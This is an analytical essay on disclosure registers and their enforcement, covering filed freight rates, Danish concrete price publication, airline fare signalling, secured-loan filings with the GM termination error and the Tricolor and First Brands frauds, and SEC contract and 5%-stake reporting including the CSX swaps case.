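Congress responded in December 1993 with the *Negotiated Rates Act of 1993*. Under its settlement terms, now in *49 USC 13709*, a shipper facing such a claim could pay 15% of the difference on loads above 10,000 pounds, and a public warehouse could pay 5%. Small businesses and charities owed nothing. In the example, a shipper with heavy loads could settle for 3 on top of the 80 it had paid and keep most of the unfiled discount. In 1994 Congress ended the filing of individual truckers' rates with the ICC. Carriers then had to show their rates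 only to shippers who asked, according to FindLaw's *The Trucking Industry Regulatory Reform Act of 1994*.

The filed-rate rule imposed a severe penalty but did little to deter violations. The carrier had the duty to file its rates, but when it didn't file a discount, the shipper had to pay the difference between the agreed rate and the filed one, usually years later and only if the carrier went bankrupt. Making the carrier forfeit that difference would have given it a reason to file, but it would also have let a carrier and a favoured shipper keep a deliberate secret rebate.

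### How open prices can help sellers

A secret discount harms the customer who does not get it, but it is also one of the main ways competitors undercut each other. Suppose two sellers of concrete have a tacit understanding to charge 100 a load. Each load costs 70, and each seller delivers 10 loads a month, for a monthly profit of 300. If one secretly offers 90 and wins all 20 loads, its monthly profit rises to 400. When the other finds out, it retaliates, and for six months both charge 80 and each earns 100 a month. The price cut gained 100 for every month it stayed secret and then cost 1,200, so it was profitable only if it stayed secret for more than a year. A register that revealed the discount after one month would make it clearly unprofitable, and the response would be faster still if AI agents set the prices and read the register.

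Denmark's competition authority believed that concrete buyers paid too much because sellers posted list prices and gave confidential discounts, which averaged more than 25%. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish them by name, so that builders could shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices of the two published grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%.

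The timing and pattern of the rise support their view that publication caused it. The authority published the first prices in April 1994 and the second set in early July. Between April and July, prices at four plants around Aarhus, Denmark, rose by 20–25% and then stayed there. The plants' prices had differed by up to 30% from their average, but by the end they were within 2–4% of it, and the biggest discounts had disappeared. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the authority published prices for only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

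Albaek and colleagues argued against attributing the price rise to construction's recovery from a recession. Danish concrete output rose by almost 20% in 1994, and builders in a hurry may bargain less, but they pointed out that output was still below its 1991 level and that the industry had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41% of production capacity and 62% of delivery capacity. Higher costs did not explain the price rise either, because wages and energy prices hardly moved and cement became cheaper.

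The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison. The authority refused to release its earlier prices, and there were no figures for regions where it had published nothing. Prices in January 1994 may have been unusually low after the recession, in which case some of the rise was a return to normal. But a general recovery would not explain why neighbouring plants with very different discounts ended up charging almost the same. The authority stopped publishing prices in 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by going up.

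The sellers probably could not have done this themselves. Albaek and colleagues noted that a trade association would have struggled to collect honest figures, because a member giving secret discounts would also have lied about them. The government solved that problem for the sellers by collecting invoices. The features that lead buyers to trust a register, such as inspection and complete entries, also make it useful to a cartel.

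### Bargaining with ticket dates

The Danish authority published prices that customers had already paid, whereas American airlines shared information about fares they might charge in the future. They jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected fares from nearly every domestic airline and sent them to the other airlines and to travel agents' booking systems at least once every working day. An airline could include the date when a new fare would go on sale or an old one would end, and could freely change or withdraw either date.

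In December 1992 the US government sued the Airline Tariff Publishing Company and eight airlines, alleging that they used the starting dates of fares to fix prices. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes the alleged scheme. One airline filed a higher fare with a starting date a few weeks away. Rivals filed the same fare and date if they agreed, or something else if they didn't. The airlines kept postponing the date until they all matched, and none lost sales in the meantime because customers couldn't yet buy the higher fare.

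In one alleged exchange, from April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta but set its own discount to expire within days. It also filed the same low fares, with the same end date and footnote code, between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its Dallas–Chicago discount back to two flights, and American dropped the Atlanta fares before they expired. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a round trip.

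The government said it had identified more than fifty such agreements. For one of them, an economist estimated that passengers on 29 of the roughly 400 affected routes had overpaid by at least $11 million. No court tested these claims, because the airlines settled without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing. Two settled on the day of the suit and the rest in March 1994.

The announced dates for fare changes were wrong 54% of the time, which made them less useful to travellers planning trips. More than a quarter of the time, a fare was still on sale at least fifteen days after its announced end date. Travel agents also could not see the footnote codes that linked fares on different routes. Rivals therefore learned much more from the database than customers did. The settlement let airlines keep publishing the fares currently for sale, but it banned advance starting dates and allowed end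 dates mainly for sales advertised to the public.

Critics of the case worried that it would discourage price cuts. FEE's *Higher Airfares Ahead?* (1994) argued that matching a competitor's low fare is not collusion. That is true, and the settlement still let airlines match each other's fares. The government objected to proposed fares that no passenger could buy.

The settlement does not seem to have achieved much. In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Miller (2010) compared routes that the case was more and less likely to affect. Prices fell during the investigation but rose after the settlement, and Miller concluded that the effect on collusion was at best temporary. The airlines may have been careful only during the investigation, or they may have found other ways to signal. In 2004 the government accused American of breaking the settlement. According to Leff,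 in *More on Signaling and Anti-Trust*, American had announced future fare changes and waited to see whether rivals would match them. The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. American Airlines* (2004) lists a further settlement that September. More recently, Modi (2026) argued that airlines' pricing algorithms may let them exchange nonpublic fare data.

### Did the railroads want the Elkins Act?

By the same reasoning, some historians and economists see the Elkins Act as a benefit to the railroads. Competing railroads had tried since the 1870s to agree on common rates, but they kept undercutting the agreed rates with secret rebates. The 1887 Act barred them from pooling their traffic or revenue, and in 1897 the Supreme Court held that a rate-setting association broke antitrust law. After the Elkins Act passed in 1903, the government prosecuted the secret price cuts that the railroads had failed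 to stop. The Pennsylvania Railroad, one of the largest, had supported the bill.

The argument about motive is convincing, but a railroad could dislike rebates without belonging to a cartel. A railroad that gave Standard Oil rebates for fear of losing its traffic would have welcomed a law against them. Small shippers also wanted the ban, and Posner attributed the rules to an interest they shared with the railroads. A small refiner might well have accepted slightly higher rates in exchange for knowing that its largest competitor paid the same.

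It is harder to say whether the Act raised freight rates in general. Large shippers lost their discounts, but railroads may have lowered some published rates to keep those shippers. In 1906 Congress also gave the ICC power to cap rates, which limited what any cartel could gain. The closest evidence comes from the 1980s, when Congress made railroads disclose terms of their contracts with grain shippers. Albaek and colleagues cite two studies that found the disclosures raised freight rates.

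The evidence is stronger for trucking. A 1955 government committee report, quoted in the Maislin dissent, found that railroads, not shippers, had demanded the regulation of truckers in the 1930s. The ICC then used its power over minimum rates to protect railroads from truckers and truckers from each other. A trucker that secretly charged less than its filed rate was breaking the law, but the filed rates were partly designed to keep prices up.

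A small shipper needed to know that no competitor was getting a better deal, but the railroads did not need to see each other's prices for that. An inspector with access to the railroads' accounts could have checked for rebates in confidence, although shippers would have had to trust the inspector.

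## Secured loans: unfiled claims lose to other creditors

American lenders routinely file public notices of their claims on borrowers' property because a lender that doesn't file can lose its place in line to another creditor. No official inspects their contracts, and no law fines them for not filing. The system works well when an honest borrower owes money to several lenders. It gives much less protection against a borrower that lies about what it owns, as prosecutors say happened at First Brands and Tricolor, two companies that collapsed in September 2025.

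### The secret lien

A lien is a claim on property that secures a debt. If the borrower doesn't pay, the lender can take the property and sell it to recover its money. A pawnbroker who lends against a watch keeps it until the customer repays, so nobody is misled about who has a claim on it. But a workshop that borrows against its machines needs them to stay in business, so it keeps them and appears to everyone else to own them free of debt.

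Suppose the workshop has pledged machines worth 120 to one lender for a loan of 100. A second lender sees the machines and lends another 100 against them. If the first claim counts in full, the second lender has security worth only 20 and had no way to find out. A supplier who delivers steel on credit could make the same mistake. Lawyers call the first lender's hidden claim a secret lien.

### A notice in place of the contract

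Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state has adopted, a lender usually has to file a short form to make its claim good against others. The lender files this form, called a financing statement, with an office of the state where the borrower is organised. It needs only the names of the borrower and the lender and an indication of the property. Anyone can then search the register under the borrower's name.

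Unlike a government registering a treaty, a lender can keep the contract, the interest rate and even the size of the loan private. Filing is therefore a small burden and reveals little to competitors. But a searcher learns only that a claim may exist. The lender doesn't have to answer a stranger's questions, so a careful searcher asks the borrower to obtain a statement of the debt from the lender.

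With the borrower's permission, a lender can file before it has lent anything, to reserve its place while the two sides negotiate. Some claims get special treatment. For example, a lender that finances a new machine can generally rank ahead of earlier lenders if it files within 20 days of delivery, so someone who searches on the tenth day might miss a claim that will rank first.

### What the lender loses by not filing

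An unfiled claim still binds the lender and the borrower. If the workshop stops paying, the lender can take the machines, and the workshop cannot object that the claim was never filed.

Lawyers call a claim "perfected" once the lender has done what is needed, usually filing, to make it good against others. In the Arizona Legislature's version of the priority rule, *Priorities among conflicting security interests in and agricultural liens on same collateral*, a perfected claim ranks ahead of an unperfected one, and perfected claims rank by date. CALI's *Part VI Priority*, a teaching text for law students, calls this the rule that the first to file or perfect wins, though lenders can agree on a different order by contract. A second lender that perfects its claim generally wins even if it knew about the first lender's unfiled claim. This saves courts from deciding who knew what, though it can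 look unfair.

If the workshop goes bankrupt, the trustee can set aside the lender's unfiled claim under section 544 of the federal Bankruptcy Code if the claim was unperfected when the case began. The workshop still owes the lender the money, but the lender has to share what is left with the ordinary creditors.

Unlike late registration of a treaty, late filing doesn't undo the harm caused by the delay. A lender that files six months after making a loan gets priority only from the filing date. If the borrower goes bankrupt within 90 days of that filing, the trustee can usually undo the lender's claim on the collateral. Once the bankruptcy has begun, it is too late to file.

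In the example, suppose the first lender advances its 100 in January and the second in March. The workshop goes bankrupt a year later with no other property and no other debts, and the machines sell for 120.

| Who filed | First lender receives | Second lender receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both, in the order they lent | 100 | 20 |
| Only the first lender | 100 | 20 |
| Only the second lender | 20 | 100 |
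| Neither | 60 | 60 |

When the workshop fails, having filed gains the first lender 80 if the second lender also filed and 40 if it didn't. On a $100,000 loan to a workshop with a 5% chance of failing, not filing costs the lender $2,000 to $4,000 on average, while the filing fee is usually well under $100. E alone is then far larger than D in the filing condition, so the lender files even if there is no fine and nobody is looking for unfiled claims.

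In the table, the second lender gains nothing by filing after the first, but only because the workshop has no other creditors. If the workshop also owed a steel supplier 100, the second lender would get 20 with a notice and 10 without one.

The two lenders together lose 80 in every row, so once both have lent, the register only affects which of them bears the loss. Its main benefit comes earlier, when the second lender searches it, finds the first lender's notice and decides to lend 20 or nothing.

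Loss of priority works better than the League's sanction, which meant little to allies who never planned to sue. A lender takes a lien mainly to be paid before other creditors, and it loses that advantage if it doesn't file. The other creditors and the trustee also stand to gain money by discovering that a lender didn't file. Unlike in trucking, the loss falls on the party that could have filed.

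A borrower could still pay a lender to keep the loan secret. In the example, it would have to offer more than the $2,000 to $4,000 that secrecy costs the lender on average, and a company desperate to look solvent might consider that cheap.

### Loose descriptions and lapsed notices

A notice can describe the property as "all assets". This protects the lender and warns others, but it doesn't show which machines or unpaid invoices secure which loan. A notice doesn't prove that any debt exists either, since a lender can file one for a planned loan that never goes ahead.

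Most notices also expire after five years unless the lender renews them during the last six months. If the first lender in the example forgets, the second moves into first place, even if it knew when it lent that it would come second. Expiry keeps the register from filling up with old claims, but if a clerk misses the renewal date, the lender can lose as much as if it had never filed.

### How General Motors' lenders lost a notice by mistake

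A lender can also end a notice by accident. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In Re* (2015) describes how this happened with a loan of about $1.5 billion to General Motors. JPMorgan acted for the lenders and had 28 notices filed around the country. By far the most important covered property including all the equipment and fixtures at 42 of the company's facilities.

JPMorgan also acted for a different group of lenders in an unrelated financing of about $300 million, secured on real estate. In September 2008 General Motors told its law firm, Mayer Brown, that it would repay the smaller debt. A junior lawyer there asked a paralegal who didn't know the transaction to search for notices against General Motors in Delaware. The paralegal found three. Two belonged to the smaller debt, and the third was the main notice for the $1.5 billion loan. The lawyer put all three on the list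 of notices to end.

Mayer Brown sent the drafts to General Motors, JPMorgan and JPMorgan's lawyers, one of whom replied, "Nice job on the documents." Nobody noticed the error. After General Motors repaid the smaller debt on 30 October, all three terminations were filed with the Delaware register. The mistake came to light only after General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, when JPMorgan told the unsecured creditors' committee. The committee sued to have JPMorgan treated as an unsecured creditor.

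The bankruptcy court sided with JPMorgan because nobody had meant to end the claim. On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit asked Delaware's highest court what state law required. The Delaware court answered that a termination is valid if the lender authorised the filing, even if the lender didn't understand what it would do. It added that lenders who could escape their mistakes would have little reason to check their filings. In January 2015 the Second Circuit held that JPMorgan had authorised the filing, so the termination counted.

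The committee didn't have to show that anybody had lent money because of the false entry, and the other creditors may have gained by luck. The strict rule still seems right, because someone searching the register can see a termination but not what the bank intended, and the bank and its lawyers could have read the file numbers before they approved them.

### Assets pledged more than once

Tricolor sold used cars to people with poor credit, lent them the money to buy, and then borrowed against those loans. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral, of which only about $1.4 billion was real. Executives allegedly pledged the same assets to several lenders and altered data to make nearly worthless loans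 look acceptable. As a result, according to prosecutors, Tricolor owed its largest lenders more than $900 million when it filed for bankruptcy.

Filing doesn't prevent this because a notice covers a class of property, while the borrower tells each lender separately which items are its collateral. A dealer might have 1,000 car loans and two lenders, each with a notice on file. The dealer sends both lenders the same list of loans but tells the second that the first has a different set. Each lender can find the other's notice, but the lists aren't on the register, so neither lender can see that the lists match. If the dealer fails, the dates on the notices help decide which lender gets the 1,000 loans, and the other gets little or nothing.

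A register that listed every car loan by the car's identification number could catch such duplicates, but it would cost more to run and reveal more about the dealer's business. Lenders can also have an independent custodian hold the original loan contracts, or send someone to inspect the records. Prosecutors say that in a secretly recorded call that August, Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, said there would be a problem if an auditor asked to see the data on screen.

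First Brands, an Ohio company that sold brakes, filters and other car parts, raised billions of dollars by selling its customers' unpaid invoices to finance firms. In *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged that some invoices were for sales that never took place, some were inflated, and some were sold to more than one firm. A list of individual invoices would expose an exact duplicate but not an invented sale. A finance firm would have to catch an invented sale by asking the customer named on the invoice or checking that the goods had left the warehouse.

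The indictment also describes debt kept off First Brands' books. Its founder, Patrick James, allegedly used companies he owned to borrow from at least three other lenders, supposedly to buy First Brands' stock of parts. Those companies pledged the parts as free of other claims, although First Brands' main lenders already had liens on them. Searchers find notices by the borrower's name, so a notice against one of James's companies would not appear in a search for First Brands. A main lender could find it only by knowing which company to look for. If the allegation is true, this was displacement, because the borrowing moved to a name that the main lenders had no reason to search.

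### Guilty pleas and trials

Much of this is still alleged, but some executives have admitted fraud. Peter Brumbergs, a former First Brands executive, pleaded guilty in January 2026. He told the judge that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and pledged collateral twice, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). His account supports the claim of double pledging, but it doesn't prove that James ordered it.

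Patrick James and his brother Edward, also a former executive, pleaded not guilty in February. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026) gave their trial date as 13 July. In April, Patrick James's lawyers complained that the government had handed over seven million pages of documents, with more to come, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Former First Brands executives push for delay in criminal trial*. The defence wanted to postpone the trial to early 2027, but prosecutors opposed the delay.

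Three Tricolor executives have pleaded guilty to fraud charges: the finance chief, another finance executive and, in June 2026, the chief operating officer. Chu has pleaded not guilty. The National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026) reports that his lawyers argue the first two are unreliable witnesses because they also admitted destroying records. The judge set the trial for 19 October 2026 and asked both sides to keep 1 February 2027 free in case he postponed it. Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count* reports that a judge refused to dismiss the main charge, which accuses Chu of running a criminal enterprise. As of early December 2026, no verdict against Chu or either James brother is known.

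The pleas leave little doubt that there was fraud at both companies. The courts have yet to decide the amounts and the founders' roles.

### First in line at First Brands

The lenders lost money regardless of the verdicts. JPMorgan, which had lost the General Motors case, wrote off $170 million on Tricolor, and its chief executive admitted that the bank had made mistakes. Although JPMorgan is a large bank with every means of searching the register, it had lent against collateral that wasn't there.

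First Brands entered bankruptcy with more than $9 billion in liabilities and almost no cash. Its existing lenders lent it another $1.1 billion to keep running, and it spent most of that by January 2026. It then failed to find a buyer for the whole business. *Judge rejects First Brands' plan to pay down debts by pursuing lawsuits* (Knauth, 2026) lists three sales, for $64 million, $80 million and $50 million, which total $194 million, less than a fifth of the $1.1 billion loan.

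The company proposed to raise the rest by suing insiders and business partners. On 24 August Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan because the lawsuits would have needed to raise $1.9 billion before First Brands could fully pay the costs of the bankruptcy, which by law come first. He decided to convert the case to a liquidation under a trustee, who will take over any lawsuits.

The rescue loan was first in line for repayment, yet some weeks before the ruling traders were quoting it at about 16 cents on the dollar, according to Claims Journal's *First Brands Bankruptcy-Payout Plan Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026). The price was that low because there was so little left to sell.

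## Securities filings: company contracts and shareholder agreements

Two US filing requirements come close to a general register of commitments. Listed companies report important contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the reports. Investors who acquire more than 5% of a company's shares report their plans and their agreements with others. But companies can redact contract terms, and since 2019 they have not needed the SEC's approval to do so. Investors can postpone their reports by holding swaps instead of shares or by denying that they are working together, and the usual fines are small compared with the profit an investor can make from a hidden stake.

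### How companies report contracts

When a listed company signs an important contract outside its ordinary business, it must announce it within four business days on Form 8-K, a short report that the SEC requires after major events. The report names the parties and describes the main terms. Unlike a secured lender, the company must also file the contract itself, as an exhibit to the 8-K or to a later periodic report.

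Most everyday sales and supply contracts are exempt unless the business depends heavily on them. The company decides whether a contract is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company also has to report only enforceable agreements on an 8-K, so it can sign a non-binding letter of intent without reporting it. Late reports are fairly easy to spot because an 8-K gives the date of the contract. As with most of the other registers, nobody has a full count of unreported contracts.

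### Blacked-out terms

Suppose the seller in the secret-rebate example is a listed company that has to include its contract with C in a public securities filing. B can look up the contract, but the seller has probably blacked out the price. The filing requirement exists to protect the seller's investors, so it does little for customers such as B.

Until 2019, a company that wanted to leave out terms from a filed contract had to ask the SEC's staff for permission. *A Guide to Redacting Commercially Sensitive Information From Exhibits* (Breheny, Brady and Kim, 2019) explains that from April of that year companies could redact terms without asking if they were immaterial and commercially sensitive. At first, publication also had to be likely to cause competitive harm. Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* reports that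 the SEC later dropped that condition, so the terms now only have to be immaterial and of a kind that the company keeps private. Skadden's *Guide to Maintaining Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information in Agreements* (2023) notes that the staff can still ask for the full text afterwards and challenge the redactions.

The SEC argued that little would be lost, because its staff rarely refused requests. From 2014 to 2018, they formally denied only one. But the Wake Forest Law Review reports that companies withdrew another 1% of requests after the staff judged the terms too important to hide, and that the staff granted 11% only after companies cut back their redactions. Advance review therefore changed about one request in eight. It may also have led companies to ask for less in the first place, but these figures don't measure that effect.

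Some redactions seem to hide bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022) summarises a study that used short selling (bets that a share price will fall) as a sign of trouble at a company. Companies that asked to redact a contract tended to have poor profits and share returns afterwards if short selling was unusually heavy, and to do well if it was unusually light. The latter result suggests that those companies were protecting valuable business information.

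*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022) found that share prices took longer to reflect the news, and insiders traded more, when a company filed a redacted contract rather than a complete one. After the 2019 change, companies redacted more often and the extra trading by insiders grew, but share prices did not adjust any more slowly. Companies with something to redact may differ from the rest in other ways, and other things changed after 2019 too, but the results still count against the assumption that redacted terms are unimportant to investors.

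### Trading before the announcement

The four-day deadline gives a company time to write an accurate report, but it also gives directors and managers time to trade on the news. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) studied their trading during that time. Its data covered nearly 43,000 purchases and sales by insiders between 2004 and 2014, according to the magazine CFO.

Mondaq's *New Study Released on the 8-K Trading Gap* reports that insiders earned an average of 0.42% per trade more than the market over a few days. When they bought shares on the open market, which is less common, they earned 1.63%.

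Insiders might have bought for reasons unrelated to the filing, so Cohen and colleagues also looked at almost 4,700 reports of important agreements with customers or suppliers, which usually raise a company's share price. Cydney Posner writes on a blog of the law firm Cooley that insiders were over 20% more likely to buy between the signing and the report than in randomly chosen periods of the same length. That is hard to explain unless some of them were using what they knew. However, Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information* notes that the study did not examine whether any trade was illegal.

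A shorter deadline would narrow the gap, but it might make the reports less accurate. Banning insiders from trading until the report appears would solve the problem more directly. Senator Chris Van Hollen sponsored a bill to do this, and Jackson supported the idea. According to Mondaq, Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chair, told Van Hollen in 2017 that companies should have their own controls against such trading.

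Even a ban on insiders trading between signature and filing would leave a loophole, because the four days allowed for filing start only when the company signs. Friedman Kaplan's *8-K Gap* notes that an insider who knows a contract is certain to go ahead could delay the formal signing and trade in the meantime.

### Investors who pass 5%

Congress passed the Williams Act in 1968 because investors were taking over companies before other shareholders knew what was happening. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares and wants to influence its control must file a Schedule 13D. The filing gives the investor's identity, the source of the money and any plans for the company. It also lists any contracts, arrangements, understandings and relationships with others involving the shares.

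This wording covers more than most of the rules discussed so far, because it includes understandings that no court would enforce. Two hedge funds cannot avoid the duty by calling their deal a gentlemen's agreement, as Britain and Italy did in 1927.

Investors who do not seek to influence control of a company, such as index funds, can file the shorter Schedule 13G instead of Schedule 13D. They certify that their intentions are passive, but they do not have to describe any plans.

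### The hidden stake in CSX

Two hedge funds showed how to build a large position without filing. In 2006 one of them, the London-based Children's Investment Fund (TCI), decided that the American railroad CSX was badly run and that its shares would rise if it changed its policies. TCI began by signing contracts called total return swaps with banks, rather than by buying shares.

Suppose a fund signs a swap with a bank on one million shares priced at $40. If the price rises to $50, the bank pays the fund $10 million, plus any dividends. If it falls to $30, the fund pays the bank $10 million. In both cases the fund also pays interest on $40 million, as if it had borrowed the money to buy the shares. The fund gains and loses like a shareholder but owns none of the shares and cannot vote them. The bank usually buys a million shares to cover its risk, so those shares are off the market and held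 by a bank that wants the fund's future business.

The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2008) records how TCI's position grew.

| Date | TCI's exposure, as a share of CSX |
|---|---|
| End of October 2006 | 1.7% |
| End of December 2006 | 8.8% |
| 22 January 2007 | 10.5% |
| 15 February 2007 | 13.6% |
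| 30 March 2007 | 14.1% |
| 18 April 2007 | 15.1% |

Until the end of March 2007, TCI's entire exposure to CSX was through swaps. TCI spread them over eight banks so that no bank would need to hedge by buying more than 5% of CSX's shares, which would have required the bank to file its own report. The finance chief of one TCI fund had told its board that swaps offered "the ability to purchase without disclosure to the market or the company". TCI also admitted that it wanted to avoid paying a higher price once other investors knew of its interest.

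TCI told CSX's managers about its stake and used the stake to pressure them. Other shareholders learned much less. On 18 April 2007 CSX mentioned in a quarterly report that TCI had a "significant economic position", but didn't give its size. TCI and a second fund, 3G, did not file a Schedule 13D until 19 December 2007, when they were preparing to nominate candidates for five of the twelve seats on CSX's board. If the swaps had counted as shares, TCI's filing would have been more than eleven months late.

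### What the courts decided

CSX sued in March 2008, and Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for it that June, two weeks before the shareholders' vote. An SEC rule treats people as owners of shares if they use a contract to avoid ownership as part of a plan to evade the reporting duty. Kaplan found that TCI had done this. He barred both funds from breaking the reporting law again but thought precedent did not let him stop them from voting their shares.

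The SEC's staff had told Kaplan that, as a general matter, an investor who only signs a swap should not be found to have evaded the law. Professor Bernard Black went further, arguing that investors may choose swaps precisely because they do not have to report them. Kaplan answered that a rule against evasion would be pointless if it covered only people who already counted as owners.

The funds appealed. Three years after the vote, in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), the judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said they disagreed about swaps and left the question open. They cancelled Kaplan's order and asked for clearer findings on whether the two funds had acted together to acquire shares.

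One of the three judges, Ralph Winter, thought Kaplan was wrong about swaps. Winter argued that investors need to know in advance when they must file, and that a swap alone gives no power over a company, because a fund that needs votes has to end the swap and buy shares at the market price. That is formally true, but Kaplan had pointed out that when a swap ends, the bank no longer needs its shares and will probably sell them, so a fund that knows when this will happen has a good chance of buying them. TCI also hoped to influence the banks' votes. In late 2007 it moved swaps on about 9% of CSX to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup, partly because it thought Deutsche Bank might vote with it.

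The appeals court agreed with Kaplan that the funds could vote. It reasoned that the law protects shareholders' ability to make an informed decision, and that they had received the information six months before the meeting. CSX objected that this made the law ineffective. The judges replied that blocking the votes might also have hurt shareholders who knew the facts and sided with the funds.

The ruling protects shareholders who are deciding how to vote, but it does nothing for those who had already sold. Someone who sold CSX shares in February 2007 did not know that one investor had an interest in 13.6% of the company and wanted to change how it was run. Like a treaty registration made just before a lawsuit, the December filing repaired the filer's legal position but did not undo the harm.

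### Working together without a written agreement

Several investors could avoid the 5% disclosure threshold by each buying 4%, so the law adds up the holdings of people who act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of shares. A group doesn't need a written contract. Courts look for a formal or informal understanding, which they usually have to infer from circumstances, as in conspiracy cases.

The evidence in the CSX case was mostly about timing. 3G had invested in TCI and first bought CSX shares in February 2007, shortly after the two funds' managers had discussed TCI's interest in the company. 3G's head met a TCI partner on 29 March and again on 26 September, and each time 3G resumed buying that day after a pause. Both funds then looked for board candidates at the same time. TCI's founder, Christopher Hohn, said he often began conversations with other funds by stating that they were not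 a group.

The main evidence against the funds being a group was that 3G sold over 40% of its shares in August and September, while TCI sold far less. Kaplan thought that partners sometimes act on their own, and concluded that the funds had been a group since 13 February at the latest. The appeals court found this conclusion too vague because Kaplan had not specified that the funds had combined to acquire shares. If they had, their shares alone passed 5% by 10 April 2007, and their report was due ten days later, but they filed it eight months after that.

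In 2022 the SEC proposed removing the word "agree" from its rule on investor groups. Many investors objected that the change would make them afraid to talk to each other, and in *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) the SEC kept the old wording and published guidance. Under the guidance, investors can form a group without an express agreement, but similar actions by two investors do not prove that they have formed one. Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Significant Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* explains that there must at least be some sign of an informal arrangement or of coordination towards a common purpose.

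The guidance also covers tips about upcoming filings. A fund that is about to file a Schedule 13D might tell a friendly investor, so that the investor will buy before the price rises. If the investor does buy, the two have probably formed a group, according to Thompson Coburn's *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023).

In July 2026 the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation with many members from finance, asked the SEC to again tighten the test for when investors count as a group. Its *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) gives the example of an index fund that agrees with an activist's criticism of a director. If both vote against the director, someone might later call them a group. The index fund would then have to file a Schedule 13D, signalling to the market that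 it wanted to influence control. The committee says large investors now often attend meetings with activists in "listen only" mode.

The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Several of the letters the committee cites date from 2022, before the guidance existed. The committee's source for the "listen only" meetings is an October 2025 panel on the Schedule 13G rules. SEC staff had issued separate, later guidance on those rules in February 2025, and that guidance may have made investors cautious.

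The committee's proposed remedy also goes too far. It would count parallel trading only if there is "documented evidence of a meeting of the minds". Investors could avoid meeting that test by agreeing in person and writing nothing down. Kaplan found that TCI had tried to limit its paper trail when it came close to what it saw as the legal limit.

### Fines, lawsuits and informers

The SEC is the main enforcer of both duties. In September 2024 it settled with 23 firms and individuals over late reports of large stakes and of trades by company insiders, for more than $3.8 million in total, according to Simpson Thacher's *Continued SEC Enforcement Sweep Leads to $3.8 Million in Penalties* (2024). Mondaq's *SEC Continues Enforcement Program Targeting Late Beneficial Ownership Reports* reports penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 for individuals and $40,000 to $750,000 for firms. All 23 settled without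 admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Many of the late filers were repeat offenders. Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement sweep targeting late beneficial ownership and insider transaction reports* says that the SEC held firms responsible for between 11 and 70 late reports of trades. Late reports are easy to detect because they contain the date of the trade, but a shareholder group that never files leaves no such evidence.

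The fines are also small beside the possible gains. Suppose an investor has just passed 5% of a company worth $10 billion and wants another 5%, which would cost $500 million at today's price. If a timely report would raise the price by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the report would cost the investor $25 million, which is D in the filing condition (D < pF + E). The largest penalty in the 2024 cases was $750,000, and E is close to zero because the investor can still vote the shares, so filing late would save the investor money even if the SEC were certain to notice. Fines for lateness alone are therefore unlikely to deter such an investor, although a proven scheme to deceive could bring much heavier penalties, and most large investors also care about their reputation with the SEC.

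Private lawsuits do little to enforce these filing rules. A company can ask a court to order an investor to comply, as CSX did, but it has to show a harm that only an order can prevent, and that harm has usually gone once the investor files. When a company fails to report a contract, an SEC rule protects it from investors' fraud claims based solely on the missing 8-K.

Auditors can help uncover hidden company contracts. They read important contracts when they check the accounts, and they can ask a customer to confirm there is no side agreement. But a company's auditors have no access to dealings between two hedge funds that own its shares.

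An employee of one of the funds might know about such dealings. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, but only in cases with penalties above $1 million. None of the individual penalties in September 2024 was that large, so someone who reported a similar case would probably get no reward.

### New deadlines and lighter rules

The 2023 changes, which took effect in February 2024, shortened the deadlines. An investor who passes 5% now has five business days to file a Schedule 13D instead of ten calendar days. Five business days usually take a week, so the change saves only about three days. Investors must report a material change of plan within two business days.

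The rules changed much more for institutions such as index funds. Under the old rule, a fund that passed 5% in January could wait to file until 45 days after the end of the year, more than twelve months later. It now has to file within 45 days of the end of the quarter, by the middle of May. Filers must also use a machine-readable format, which makes the register easier to search.

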